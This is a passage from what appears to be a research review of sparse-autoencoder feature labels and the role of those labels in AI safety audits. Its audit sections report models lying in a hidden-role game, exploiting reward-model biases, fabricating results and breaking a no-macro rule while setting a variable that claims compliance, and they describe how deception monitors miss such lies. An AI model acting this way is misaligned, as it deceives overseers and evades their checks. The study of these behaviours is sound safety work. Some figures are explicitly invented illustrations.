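The experts' hand-made verdicts were much better than the classifier's. Counted alone, they had macro-F1 scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63, compared with 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25 for the classifier's extensions. Combining all three experts gave 0.62. Most of the large gain over any single session came from replacing the classifier's verdicts with hand-made ones, since every feature in the reference set had at least one hand-made verdict. Voting mattered for only 33 features and added a net nine correct verdicts.

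### How far experts agree

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two experts agree on 75% of features and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.58. Kim and colleagues report values from 0.48 to 0.66, usually described as moderate to substantial agreement. The coverage figures imply that the three pairs of experts had only 16, 18 and 25 hand-labelled features in common. If the κ values come from those features, they are very rough estimates.

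The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated "well explained" from "noisy", the distinction that an abstention depends on. They also disagreed about what the explainers had missed, with one expert's session ending with 70 features under missed syntax and another's with 1,187.

The similar totals for the noisy class are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Two judges who each called a random 45% of features noisy would have identical totals but agree on only about half of the features, with a κ of zero. The same limitation applies to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), where GPT-4o and human annotators sorted 100 features into "Low", "High" and "Undiscernible" with nearly identical percentages in each category. They could still have put different features in the "Undiscernible" class.

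The order in which people see the evidence also affects their verdicts. One of the DECODE experts read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing", and the expert rejected the labels because few examples seemed to match. On a second look, the expert found the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed three verdicts this way. The other two experts formed their own hypotheses from the examples first and did not have this problem.

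### How many noisy verdicts are right

The main text of the DECODE paper gives the recall of noisy verdicts but not their precision, which is what someone reading an abstention needs. The precision depends on the true share of noisy features, π. If the experts find a share r of them and call a share v of all features noisy, then

precision = r · π/v

With r at 77%, the middle of the experts' range, and v at 45%, half of the noisy verdicts would be right if π were about 30%.

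The same rates allow a rough projection for accepted labels. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features. About 76 of them are split concepts or have labels that miss a pattern, as in the experts' average totals, and the rest are either noisy or well explained. If 450 are noisy, the score-only rule accepts 58% of those, or 261, along with 84% of the 474 well-explained ones, or 398. About 40% of those accepted labels are false. The table repeats this for other values of π, using the middle of the experts' ranges and assuming that every noisy feature they miss ends up as "well explained":

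| True share of noisy features | False among labels the rule accepts | False among labels an expert session accepts | Noisy verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 9% | 34% |
| 30% | 25% | 15% | 51% |
| 45% | 40% | 25% | 77% |

This illustration isn't an estimate of the error rate for SAE labels. The experts' own 45% can't show which row applies, because the accuracy of that figure is in question. The recall figures also come from a set skewed towards hard cases, because the interface deliberately showed the experts ambiguous features. On a random sample, both kinds of error would probably be rarer.

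Another weakness of the reference set is that it relies on the same 20 examples and the same screen that the experts used. One author of the study labelled the features independently of Claude Opus 4.8, then read the model's reasons and decided every verdict. The author did not see the experts' verdicts and spent about two minutes per feature, roughly twice as long as the experts did. But if the 20 examples didn't show a pattern, the author, the model and the experts would all miss it, and the reference set would confirm the false abstention.

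Some features in the noisy class probably do have a meaning. Kim and colleagues note that features with several patterns, and features that are about the model's output, may deserve their own category. Parkhamchuk and Payne put the output-driven share at about 15% of the features they examined. Only one feature in seven failed Paulo and Belrose's intruder test. They used other SAEs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between one in seven and nearly half is large enough to make the higher figure suspect.

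### Giving the explainer a laboratory

The DECODE experts could only look at fixed examples. One of them asked for a box to type in new text and see whether the feature activated. Several research teams have built explainer agents that can do this. The agents propose a label, write texts to test it and revise the label.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) applies such agents to features that are difficult to interpret. The agents' labels predicted activations with 7.7% greater accuracy than labels from existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to activate on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. The paper suggests that many "uninterpretable" features may just need more than one attempt. That seems plausible, but the average gain doesn't show how many features became interpretable. It could come from a few features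 that became clear, or from small improvements to labels that remained poor.

The nearest thing to a count comes from *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, the agent described what activates it, what amplifying it promotes, and how the two are connected. All three descriptions passed for 20 features at the first attempt and for 200 after up to ten rounds of revision.

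The descriptions of inputs were good from the start, with an average score that rose from 83% to 93%. The descriptions of outputs improved far more, from 33% to 70%. Many of the initial failures were therefore features with a decent description of their inputs but a bad description of their outputs, so it would be wrong to conclude that 180 meaningless features had gained a meaning.

A second experiment is better evidence about false abstentions. Liu and colleagues set aside 50 features and let the agent practise on 120 others, storing what it learned from successful revisions. Before practice, 29 of the 50 features passed all three tests; afterwards, 46 did. The features and tests had not changed, so most of the 21 early failures were due to the agent.

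Their feature 3450, in layer 18, shows how a feature can look dead even after a careful search. The agent tried each of 255,994 vocabulary tokens at the start of a text, and none activated the feature. When it repeated the search with the word "Despite" in front of each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". The label based on those tokens passed its tests perfectly. A pipeline that had stopped after the first search would have returned NO-EVIDENCE.

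### What an agent's success leaves open

The input test in this study doesn't require the agent's label to cover the texts that normally activate the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the label and near misses that don't. The label passes if at least 80% of the fitting texts activate the feature and at least 80% of the near misses do not.

Another layer-18 feature, number 1830, got a perfect result for the label "Italian prepositional articles" (words such as "nel" and "nella"). Yet the 45 activating examples stored on Neuronpedia mostly involve the English word "the", and none contains any of the 22 tokens from the agent's first search. The label correctly describes part of what the feature does, but it leaves out most of what an auditor would see. It should count as a partial label under SEVERAL until someone explains the rest.

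Win rates can also make an agent look better than it is. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared a one-shot label with labels from four rounds of refinement. A refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each one-shot label was ranked against four refined ones, so a refined label would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The win rates alone are therefore not evidence that refinement helped, and with GPT-4o mini the one-shot label ranked first more often than the average refined label.

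The individual cases are more persuasive. The one-shot label for one feature was about knowledge and troubleshooting in technology, and the agent found that the text also had to be in informal French. For another feature, unrelated labels such as "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" still fit about equally well, so the agent flagged the feature as having several meanings instead of choosing one label.

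The "several meanings" flag needs its own check on noisy features. It depends on how the labels rank against each other and on a minimum rating from a language-model judge. Equally bad labels for a noisy feature would also rank close together, so only the judge's rating would prevent a false flag. *NeuronScope* (2026) and *SAGE* (2025) also look for several explanations per component, which should reduce false abstentions but could produce a list of labels for noise.

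Parkhamchuk and Payne give the most sobering account of an agent. Besides the seven labels that missed an effect on the output, their hand check had found seven that were too broad or too narrow, three that were unclear and two that were factually wrong. One of the wrong ones was "short substrings", for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u". They then built an agent to fix such errors and compared it with EleutherAI's pipeline and with human experts on 27 features:

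| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| EleutherAI's pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

By these scores, the agent did not improve the labels on average. It did correct some, including one that wrongly linked a feature about television to the preposition "on". But it sometimes found the right label halfway through a run and then made it worse. On one feature, it reworded its label 45 times without running any further experiments, for a 2% gain in score.

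The human labels scored lowest, which is a problem for anyone who abstains on low scores. A threshold of 70% on detection would reject the average human label and accept the average automated one. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the human labels the best of the three because they covered weak activations and exceptions, so they blame the test. But they set the criteria for that judgment themselves, and the experts' labels may have been too complicated to be useful.

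### A protocol for checking abstentions

No published study combines all the checks needed to verify an abstention, so the protocol below is a proposal. Numbers without a named source are invented. The protocol starts with a pipeline that has abstained on 45% of an SAE's features.

**1. Planted components with no meaning.** These can be made with the same recipes as the planted training cases, but they must not be components the explainer trained on. For example, the pipeline might abstain on 92 out of 100.

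**2. Planted components with a known meaning.** A test component can be made by choosing a rule, such as "tokens ending in u", marking the tokens in real text that fit it, and giving them activation strengths copied from a real feature. The rules should range from easy to hard. Some should combine two unrelated patterns, and some should depend on an earlier word, as feature 3450 does. Real features with a confirmed effect are better for testing explanations of output effects, because marking text doesn't change what a model outputs. If the pipeline abstains on 12 out of 100 components with a known meaning, its wrongful abstention rate on that set is 12%.

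These two rates give a first estimate of the precision. If s is the abstention rate on meaningless components, f the rate on meaningful ones and v the rate on the real SAE, then v = πs + (1 − π)f, and so

π = (v − f)/(s − f)

Here π is (0.45 − 0.12)/(0.92 − 0.12) ≈ 41%, and the share of abstentions that are right is sπ/v ≈ 84%. Planted cases can't replace reviewing real ones, because the estimate depends heavily on how hard the planted cases are. If the pipeline wrongly abstains on 30% of real meaningful features instead of 12%, π falls to 24% and only about half of the abstentions are right.

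**3. Two people should review real components without seeing the explainer's verdicts.** They get a random sample of 200 components on which the explainer abstained, mixed with components whose labels were accepted and both kinds of planted case. Each reviewer writes a description from the examples before seeing anyone else's, and can test the component on new texts. A third person settles disagreements. People also see patterns in noise, so any label a reviewer proposes has to pass the usual tests on unseen texts. The planted cases will show how often reviewers make this mistake.

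If the reviewers find a meaning in 30 of the 200, the observed rate of false abstentions is 15%, and the true rate is at most about 20% by the exact bound used for accepted labels. The reviewers should also record a reason code, but expect less agreement on it. When two researchers rated 40 descriptions for Liu and colleagues, κ was 0.83 for whether a description was plausible but only 0.58 for the type of connection between a feature's inputs and outputs.

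Language models can't yet replace these reviewers. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), model judges could leave a label empty, but they labeled all 25 features of a standard SAE, and 24 and 21 out of 25 in two newer designs. Nearly all of those features may have had a meaning, but we can't tell because the sample contained no planted noise.

**4. Trying again with a stronger explainer.** An agent that can run experiments should try to explain the same 200 features on which the original explainer abstained. At the $0.39 to $1.70 per feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne report, this costs $78 to $340. Trying every feature in DECODE's noisy class would cost roughly $2,900 to $12,500.

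An agent that tries many labels may find one that passes by luck. If a useless label has a 2% chance of passing a test, an agent that tries ten has an 18% chance of at least one pass. The agent should therefore submit one final label for a single test on fresh texts, including texts that normally activate the feature. It should also try to label the planted components that have no meaning. If it finds passing labels for 24% of the abstentions and 4% of the planted components, at least (0.24 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04) ≈ 21% of the abstentions were probably wrong. The real share could be higher, because the agent will miss some meanings.

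**5. Draw a calibration curve for the verdict.** The oracle experiments calibrated confidence in an answer, but an abstention needs a separate probability that there is nothing to describe. A small classifier could estimate it from the intruder score, the best score of any failed label and the number of different approaches that failed. The reviewed abstentions then show whether to believe it:

| Stated chance of no meaning | Verdicts reviewed | Verdicts confirmed |
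|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 60 | 27 (45%) |
| 0.7–0.9 | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 57 (95%) |

Overall, 72% of these verdicts are right, which is too few to justify saying flatly that a feature has no meaning. In the top row, most of the verdicts are wrong. The pipeline could reserve NO-PATTERN for features above 0.9, mark the others "unresolved", and retry the most doubtful ones first.

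## What false labels and missing labels cost in safety audits

A safety audit checks a model for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, usually before its release. Because of a false label, auditors can end up investigating a problem that doesn't exist or believing they have ruled out a real one. A missing label can lead them to overlook a relevant component. The harm from either error depends on what the auditors use the labels for.

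### How labels enter an audit

Auditors search feature labels for words such as "deception", monitor chosen features across many transcripts, and read descriptions of the activations at particular tokens. A search matches only the labels, so it returns features whose labels falsely contain the search term and misses features that have no label.

Anthropic has used features and activation descriptions in its audits. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, lists activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (estimates of how features cause a particular output) as practical tools. Anthropic also monitored features while training a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of that model's system card, describes a pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts and used features for reward hacking, deception, distress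 and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it). *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, mentions a 99th-percentile cut-off for flagging transcripts. Such a cut-off flags the most extreme transcripts even if none of them is deceptive, so the number of flags doesn't measure how much deception there is.

The best-documented cases come from NLAs, the models that turn an activation into text. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions of one such transcript mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five transcripts, each with an answer in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned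 the language of the coming answer and almost never any other foreign language. The team suspected faulty training data and then found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

In another case, the descriptions mentioned deception. Testers had rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 called the tool, then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An auditor searching the descriptions for "deception" could have concluded that the model had planned to mislead the user. But the word came up only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that its answer depended more on that result than on the tool's.

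Claims about motives are harder to check because a reader can't confirm or refute them from the source text. Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA's text described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs also showed apparent reasoning about a grader in Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks whose prompts never mentioned grading.

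Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA's description by editing it. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the edit, as they had with the planned rhyme. Odd answers became much more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the behaviour was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered it, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

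### How far the developers trust the descriptions

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, warns that the explanations can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers read them for themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give some support for this practice. They found that NLAs tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All three results concern claims about the source text, which a judge can check. They may not carry over to claims about what the model wants or believes.

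An explanation of behaviour is easier to test if it predicts what would happen after a change to the prompt, as in the "champagne" experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) builds an evaluation from such experiments. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. In one investigation, a model stopped or started misstating a function's range when the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". The paper warns that many compelling explanations are probably partly wrong. Bazzani and Mossing cite its finding that NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the results of such edits. An auditor with a persuasive explanation should therefore still run the experiment.

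Counts based on descriptions need similar care. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them showed awareness of being tested. For Opus 4.6, this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified (a coding benchmark), and less than 1% of real conversations.

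Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. The measure fell or stayed level when they made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but Fraser-Taliante and colleagues caution against reading the percentages as absolute rates.

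If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript would produce a false flag in about 5% of transcripts. If the model's awareness of being tested showed at only 2% of tokens, the same sample would miss it 36% of the time. On a blackmail test, the NLA measure of this awareness was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

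The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions seem to have identified the topic correctly, but the auditors were not trying to detect that topic.

### Silent "deception" features

The same confusion between topic and behaviour may explain a more worrying result. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hidden-role game based on Secret Hitler. Each model was given an invented transcript in which it was the Fascist Leader and, in the sixth round, other players demanded to know its party. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game, and nobody enforced the rule against lying. All 38 models lied at least once.

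The team then searched the labels of public SAEs for Google's Gemma models, using keywords such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Four of the features they found had these labels:

- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably during the lies. The other four features did not activate during most of them, so an auditor who relied on those four would have been falsely reassured.

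The study is small, with between two and 30 trials per model. DeLeeuw and colleagues prompted the models to play "ruthlessly", and they give neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for any feature. They also found that the deception features were mostly inactive on examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 hid insider trading from its managers. But in those examples Gemma was reading another model's lie, which may not involve the same features as telling one.

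DeLeeuw and colleagues take their results as evidence that automatic labels fail to capture strategic dishonesty. But the labels may have been accurate, and the researchers may have used them for the wrong purpose. An explainer writes its label from texts that activate the feature, so "deception and betrayal" might describe a feature that activates on stories about betrayal. Such a feature might not activate when a model lies by writing "I am a Liberal", because the sentence isn't about lying. The feature that did activate also fits this explanation, since a game of hidden roles involves a lot of secrecy.

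However, the game's rules are themselves about deception. They introduce it as a game of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and discuss what happens to players who lie. If the four features respond to text on that subject, at least some of them should activate on the rules. A simple test would record each feature separately on the rules, on dishonest speeches and on honest speeches from the same game:

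| Rules | Dishonest speech | Honest speech | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Silent | Silent | The label fits text about deception, but the feature doesn't detect lies |
| Silent | Silent | Silent | The label is false or too broad |
| Active | Active | Active | The feature follows the game or its vocabulary |
| Silent | Active | Silent | The feature may detect lies and deserves further tests |

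The published results don't separate these cases. The topic reading seems plausible for "misinformation in news contexts", since a feature with that label was unlikely to detect lies in a board game. It seems less plausible for "deception and manipulation". Until someone runs the test, an audit can't count the inactivity of these features as evidence of honesty under either reading.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. In the SAE that had labels, the features that differed most included "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation", so features without a suspicious label can still carry useful information. But executing an illegal trade isn't the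 same as lying about it. The team also used the same prompts to choose the features and to display the difference, and with 149 prompts, some of the roughly 65,000 features would separate the groups by chance.

### What silence is worth

The value of silence depends on how often the feature catches real deception. Let p be the share of transcripts that are deceptive, r the share of those that activate the feature (its catch rate), and f the share of honest transcripts that activate it (its false-alarm rate). If the feature stays silent, the chance that the transcript is deceptive is

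p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For illustration, take 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Catch rate | Deceptive, caught | Deceptive, missed | False alarms | Chance of deception after silence | Chance of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 45 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 45 | 10% | 10% |

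When a feature with a 90% catch rate does not activate, the probability of deception falls from 10% to 1.2%. With a 20% catch rate, it falls only to 8.6%, even though the auditor sees the same label. In the last row, the feature activates equally often on honest and deceptive transcripts, so it provides no information about deception.

Adding features helps only if they catch different lies. If four features each caught 20% of lies and made independent errors, the probability of a lie would fall to about 5.3% when none of them activated. If all four responded to the same discussions of betrayal, it would stay near 8.6%. A search for "deception" will tend to find features with overlapping labels, so an auditor shouldn't assume that their errors are independent.

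An auditor can measure how reliably a feature detects lies by testing it on transcripts known to be deceptive. If the feature activates on all of 29 such transcripts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of lies of that kind. The result may not hold for other kinds of lies. For example, a feature that detects lies in a board game may miss a coding agent that invents test results.

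### Changing behaviour by label

Auditors also use labels to decide which features to amplify or suppress. If suppressing a "deception" feature made a model honest, auditors would have a useful way to control the model and good evidence that the label is correct.

DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. Suppressing the deception features one at a time did not stop the model from lying. It lied at both the lowest and the highest setting of the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The method did work on simpler concepts. For example, suppressing a feature for bananas kept bananas out of the text.

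There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the answer much less coherent. Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly. That feature is evidently connected with lying, although suppressing it did not stop the model from lying. The model may be able to produce the same lie in several ways, so a failed suppression is weaker evidence against a label than it first appears, but it is enough to rule out the feature as a safety control.

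Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found that even ordinary features can be hard to control. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence about its favourite sport. Amplifying a tennis feature by a factor of 1 changed the answer from baseball to soccer, and only a factor of 2 produced tennis. Amplifying a feature for coffee's effects on health made the model write about coffee at a factor of 5, tea at 6 and with faulty grammar at 8.

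In one example, a feature has a label that a safety auditor might search for, "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The feature also activates on photographic exposure. Suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras and the advice to wear protective glasses from a text about chemistry experiments. An auditor who suppressed this feature to make a model talk less about hazards might make its advice less safe.

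A label can make a feature look like a relevant monitor when it is useless as one. Ronge and colleagues list a feature labelled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" that activates on 93.88% of tokens. Anyone who treated each activation as a sign of reasoning about oversight would flag almost every token.

Ronge and colleagues selected these examples to show that failures are easy to find, so the examples don't give a failure rate, and most of the features they steered have nothing to do with safety. Still, the examples suggest a minimum test for any feature an auditor wants to use as a control. The auditor should steer the feature at several strengths in both directions, include prompts on unrelated topics, and compare the effects with those of random features.

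### False alarms and wasted work

A false alarm takes time to investigate. Jakkli and colleagues found that 49.4% of an activation oracle's answers were vague or generic. They also tested whether the oracle could detect when a model lacked information. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that left out something necessary, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then asked the oracle about phrases in the model's reasoning that could occur with either version, such as "No, because it's a".

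| Problem | Reasoning at the tested phrase | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

When nothing was missing, the oracle reported missing information 59% of the time. Based on the first two rows, if half of all problems were incomplete, such a report would raise the probability that a given problem was incomplete from 50% to only 57%. In the third row, where the tested words were the same as in the first, even that small difference disappeared. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly named the missing information. The activations at such bland phrases may contain no trace of the model's confusion, in which case no explainer could have found it, and the right answer would have been that the activations don't show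 whether anything is missing.

Specific answers were not always better than vague ones. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described missing information about fish and a model considering how many eggs two hens had laid. An auditor would spot this mistake at once. A vague answer such as "uncertain about its calculations" may waste more time, because it fits almost any maths problem and nothing can refute it.

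Jakkli and colleagues also asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, at about 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. An auditor who investigated every answer would therefore check about 20 to find one that revealed something new.

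Bauer and colleagues argue that a bad threshold causes some of these poor results. They cite the test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where an oracle that nearly always answered "No" had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83.

This reply is convincing for their own test, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy. A bad threshold can lower an AUROC only if the calculation uses yes-or-no answers instead of continuous scores, in which case an oracle that always answers "No" gets 0.5. The two teams also used different tests. And a habit of answering "No" can't explain the missing-information results, where the oracle answered "Yes" too often.

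*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the critique, recommends asking the oracle the same question without giving it any activations. If the answer stays the same, it may come from the oracle's general knowledge. This check would save auditors a lot of work. The paper also says the limitations look fixable. Bauer and colleagues' improved training supports that, although they report that their own oracles still hallucinate frequently.

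Even an accurate method produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken, and used NLAs to detect when the model secretly made up a result. The false-positive rate was about 1%. Suppose that one in 1,000 real transcripts contains a made-up result and that the method catches all of them. In 100,000 transcripts, it would raise 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Reviewing the false alarms at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours.

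NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the compute needed by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This made fabrications easier to detect as long as the average covered only the fabricated passage. But it made a secret word harder to detect, because the word showed mainly at the start of the model's answer and the average diluted it. Auditors who average activations to save compute should therefore report it, because they are most likely to miss brief signals.

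### What a missing label costs

An explainer that abstains avoids the false alarms and false reassurance that come from a wrong label. But the unlabeled component may still affect what the model does, as Sun and colleagues' feature that tracks the model's uncertainty did. An explainer would probably have found no label for that feature.

One way to limit the harm from abstaining is to count the unlabeled features, both as a share of all features and as a share of the activity. Suppose a pipeline labels 9,011 of an SAE's 16,384 features, or 55%. If 64 features are active on a typical token and 40 of them have no label, the labels cover only 38% of the active features. The second figure is more relevant to someone reading a transcript.

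Components left without a label ("blanks") also need monitoring. An auditor can compare each blank's activation on known examples of bad behaviour with its activation on similar harmless ones. With 7,373 blanks and a 1% chance of a false match for each, about 74 would seem relevant by chance, so the auditor should choose candidates on one set of transcripts and test them on another. A blank that passes can serve as a monitor, identified only by its number. Naming it "deception" at that point would be a mistake, because the auditor knows only which transcripts it separates.

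The remaining blanks need random checks by people, but these have limits too. If a person examines 200 random blanks and finds none that matters for safety, up to 1.5% of the blanks could still matter, by the same exact bound that the pipeline uses for label errors. That would be about 110 of the 7,373 blanks. The check makes it unlikely that relevant blanks are common, but it can't rule out a few important ones.

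An SAE can lack a feature for a concept that auditors need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. This training gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an auditing agent won if it found their common cause. The SAE had features for individual habits but apparently none for the idea of reward-model bias. Labelling every feature perfectly would not have filled that gap, so coverage does not measure how much of the model auditors understand.

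### Which costs researchers have measured

The auditing game also comes closest to measuring how much good descriptions help. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs found the common cause in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without them. SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, simple searches worked well and NLAs added nothing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLAs there as almost a distraction.

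With a success rate of 15%, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. If one model in ten had such a hidden motive, and the agent never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the probability of a hidden motive from 10% to only 8.6%. Real audits use more methods and more than one run, so they should do better, but a report that an audit found nothing should also state the audit's success rate.

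These experiments compare whole tools, so they don't show how much harm a 5% or 20% rate of false labels would do, or how that compares with leaving the same labels blank. The case studies describe useful leads but don't report how many others came to nothing or how many hours those took. An organisation that sets a threshold for its own audits will therefore have to make its own estimates of the harm and the wasted time.

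Researchers could get better estimates from the auditing game by giving the same agent the same SAE several times, with 0%, 10% or 30% of the labels swapped between features. In matching runs, they could delete those labels instead. The difference in success rates and working time would show whether a false label does more harm than a missing one. I expect false labels to do more harm when the agent trusts them without testing, and the gap to shrink when it checks each lead.

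### A model audit statement

Until such measurements exist, an audit can at least publish the figures that readers need to judge its labels. The statement below is a template for one SAE, and all its numbers are invented. "Unresolved" means the evidence about a feature was too weak to return NO-PATTERN.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | We examined one SAE with 16,384 features at one layer of the release version of the model. We did not examine other layers. |
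| Coverage | We labelled 9,011 features (55%). On a typical token, 38% of the active features have a label. |
| Label error | We checked 200 random labels and found 10 wrong. The error rate is at most 8.3%, with 95% confidence. We fixed the confidence threshold before this check. |
| Safety labels | We checked all 40 labels that mention deception and removed the 20 that were wrong. |
| Reasons for abstention | We left 7,373 features blank: 1,966 NO-EVIDENCE, 492 NOT-IN-WORDS, 2,130 NO-PATTERN and 2,785 unresolved. |
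| Abstention error | Reviewers examined 200 of the NO-PATTERN and unresolved features and found a meaning for 30 (15%). |
| Tests of labels | We used unseen texts, shuffled labels and close negatives for every label. For the remaining deception labels, we also used translations into four languages, neighbouring features, a second SAE and amplification. |
| Monitoring | The deception features together caught 12 of 60 known lies (20%) and flagged 15 of 300 honest transcripts (5%). We do not treat their silence as evidence of honesty. |
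| Blank features | We compared all blanks on harmful and harmless transcripts. Three passed a second test on new transcripts, and we now monitor them without labels. |
| Activation descriptions | NLAs produced 14 leads. Prompt edits or training data confirmed nine and refuted three. Two remain open, and no conclusion in this audit depends on them. |
| Limits | The known lies came from games and coding tasks. We have not measured the catch rate for other kinds of deception. |
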